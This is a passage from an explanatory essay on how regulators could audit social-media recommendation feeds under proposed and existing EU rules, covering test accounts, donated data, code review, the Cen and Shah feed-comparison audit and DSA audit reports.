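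A law that sets a limit should therefore state who has to prove what. The EU's proposed KIDS Act would put the burden of proof on companies. In the Commission's words, "it is for platforms to show they are safe by design" (Rijo, 2026, *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*).

The company also must not know which items the inspector will draw. Reuters reported in December 2025 that regulators in Japan had looked for scam ads in Meta's public ad library. Meta's staff repeated the searches that outsiders were likely to make and removed the scams they found. This took down some real scams, but it also made the library look cleaner than the platform as a whole.

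### Where the evidence comes from

**Test accounts** let outsiders approximate the swap test. In *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (2022), Boeker and Urman ran automated accounts that differed in one behavior, such as which videos they watched for longer. Every behavior they tested changed the recommendations, and following an account had the strongest effect, then liking, then viewing time. This is good evidence that TikTok used those signals, but the method is weaker at proving that a platform has stopped using one. Identical accounts often get different feeds because of timing and random choices, so the inspector has to show that accounts with different viewing records differ no more than identical accounts do.

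**Donated data** come from real people, usually through a browser extension. For Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022), more than 20,000 volunteers shared their YouTube recommendations. When a volunteer rejected a video, the extension sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or, for a control group, none. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of similar unwanted recommendations, and "Not interested" only 11%. YouTube objected that its controls aren't meant to block whole topics. Outsiders can use such data to estimate a quantity that a rule would limit, though volunteers who install an extension like this may not be typical users.

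**Code and documents** can reveal what tests miss. Volkswagen's diesel cars met emissions limits in the laboratory because their software detected the test and reduced emissions during it. *How They Did It* (Contag et al., 2017) examined about 900 versions of engine software and found a potential cheating mechanism in more than 400. A feed could likewise treat suspected test accounts differently. But people who read source code also have to confirm that the company runs that code, which those who study X's published code can't do.

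People with **inside access** can make comparisons that nobody else can. Twitter had kept a random group of users on a chronological timeline since 2016, and Huszár and colleagues used that group as a baseline in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2022). In six of the seven countries they studied, the ranked timeline amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. Several of the researchers worked at Twitter, so the study depended on the company's cooperation.

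European Commission rules adopted in July 2025 let researchers at recognized institutions apply through national regulators for non-public data from the largest platforms, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. A researcher studying a ban could ask for past experiment results, which would be more useful than another sample of posts.

### Comparing a feed with what the user asked for

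Cen and Shah (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, propose an audit that needs neither the ranking formula nor a list of banned signals. It compares the feed the platform shows, called the filtered feed, with a "natural" feed of what the user has agreed to see, for example by following accounts. The regulator takes four steps:

1. Estimate from each feed what a reader would learn about a topic, such as the average stance of posts on a new tax.
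2. Set a threshold δ that the gap between the two estimates would exceed by chance in only a share ε of checks if both feeds came from the same source.
3. Count a check as failed if the gap is larger than δ.
4. Investigate the platform if more than a share α of the checks fail.

People learn different things from the same posts, and the regulator can't observe these differences. Cen and Shah therefore run the test for "the most gullible user", an imaginary reader who draws the most precise unbiased estimate possible from the feed. They argue that if ranking doesn't noticeably change what this reader learns, it won't noticeably change what anyone else learns. Their theorem covers only a one-sided test of a single quantity, so for a real feed with many topics, their argument is closer to a plausible assumption than a proven result.

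Suppose each feed contains 100 posts whose stances have a standard deviation of 1. With ε at 5%, δ is 0.28. If α is 10%, the platform can shift the average stance by about 0.09 before too many checks fail. With 10,000 posts in each feed, it can shift the average by only 0.009.

Cen and Shah prove that if the world never changes, the permitted difference shrinks to zero as the user sees more posts. If the world keeps changing, the user remains uncertain and the platform keeps some freedom. In that case, the platform may lose no reward under the rule, provided its reward peaks at a moderate distance from the natural feed. It can even gain by showing more varied posts. These results come from a mathematical model and simulations, not a trial on a real service.

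The procedure works as a limit on influence but would be a poor check on a ban, because a feed ranked purely by watch time passes if its posts have the same average stance as the natural feed's. The natural feed also isn't neutral, since the ranked feed on X had led people to follow different accounts. An audit that starts from those accounts would count that influence as the user's own choice.

### What European auditors check

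The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the results for 23 services. No auditor gave a negative opinion on compliance with the rules for recommenders. A year earlier, 13% to 25% of opinions were negative, depending on the rule.

Those rules require a platform to explain the main parameters of its recommenders and offer a version without profiling. They don't forbid engagement as a target, so a positive opinion isn't evidence that a company has dropped it. Many platforms also gave too little detail about how they weight the parameters for a reader to identify the target.

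Auditors either tested the recommenders directly or combined direct tests with a review of the company's internal controls, such as a required approval before anyone changes a ranking. KPMG found no service whose controls were good enough to rely on alone. This would be a problem for a ban, because direct tests only cover the days they are run, and auditors would need good controls to cover the rest of the year.

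A broader rule can be easier to check. Under the ban on profiled ads for minors, several platforms stopped showing minors any ads at all. Auditors could then treat any ad shown to a minor as an error, without working out whether it was based on profiling. They found technical faults that had let some ads through.

Auditors couldn't reach a conclusion on whether several social media platforms had met their duties to assess and reduce risks, because the European Commission was still investigating those platforms. The next reports are now public, and Scott and Jahangir (2026) describe a searchable library of them in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. Comparing a company's reports over several years can also produce evidence. The European Commission (2026) notes in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* that the risk from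 scam ads stayed largely unchanged across Meta's first four annual assessments.

### What the proposed laws would add

Article 10 of the KIDS Act would need several kinds of check. An inspector could use the swap test to check its default ban on implicit signals and its ban on data from outside the service. The inspector would have to look at the weights to check that stated preferences get primary weight, and measure what minors see to check that the service doesn't expose them to risky content, including through repetition.

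Large platforms would have to file audited compliance plans within 30 days, according to Rijo. A plan can commit a company to keep its experiment logs and name the person who approves changes, but someone would still have to test the running feed. The Commission also promises to investigate violations within 90 days (Telecompaper's *EU presents plans for online age checks in new Kids Act legislation*), much faster than the two years it took to reach a preliminary view of TikTok's addictive design.

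Article 29 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban undermining compliance with the Act's chapter on digital fairness. Sibony and colleagues note that the ban extends to interface design, so a company that had to let users turn off an addictive feature could break the ban by asking them every evening to turn it back on. A regulator wouldn't need a new rule for each method of evasion. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, any breach of the chapter would also count as unfair in itself, so the regulator wouldn't have to prove unfairness.

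The clause is only as broad as the duties it protects. The act doesn't ban engagement as a target, so a company that raised watch time by means the chapter doesn't cover would not undermine compliance with any duty.

### Whether a ban is easier to enforce

There are strong reasons to think bans are easier to enforce than limits, as long as the ban names a signal or a visible feature. A ban leaves no threshold to argue over, and a single ranking that changes in response to a banned signal proves that the company has broken the ban. Finding one harmful clip doesn't show that a company has exceeded a cap that permits some.

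Critics object that banning a target often means banning a purpose, which is harder to prove than an outcome. Outside researchers can count how many videos about sadness a feed shows to a test account registered as a 14-year-old. But proving that the company meant to keep a 14-year-old watching depends on internal documents, which its staff can learn to write with a regulator in mind.

The critics are right that purpose is hard to prove, but so are outcomes when the law requires a link to harm. In November 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had neither properly assessed nor reduced the risk of "rabbit holes", in which the feed keeps recommending similar videos on subjects such as isolation or body image (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). The Commission can establish that failure by examining TikTok's own assessments and safeguards,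 without proving that the feed made a particular teenager ill.

Article 9 of the KIDS Act would cover designs "intended or likely" to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors, according to *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026). A regulator could therefore rely on either a memo showing intent or usage data showing the likely effect.

A ban on a signal is easy to check partly because it covers so little. A feed can ignore watch time and still rank by likes, which favor many of the same clips. A regulator could therefore combine the swap test with a yearly measurement of how long minors use the app at night. If the feed passes the test but night use doesn't fall, the regulator should then request the experiment logs.
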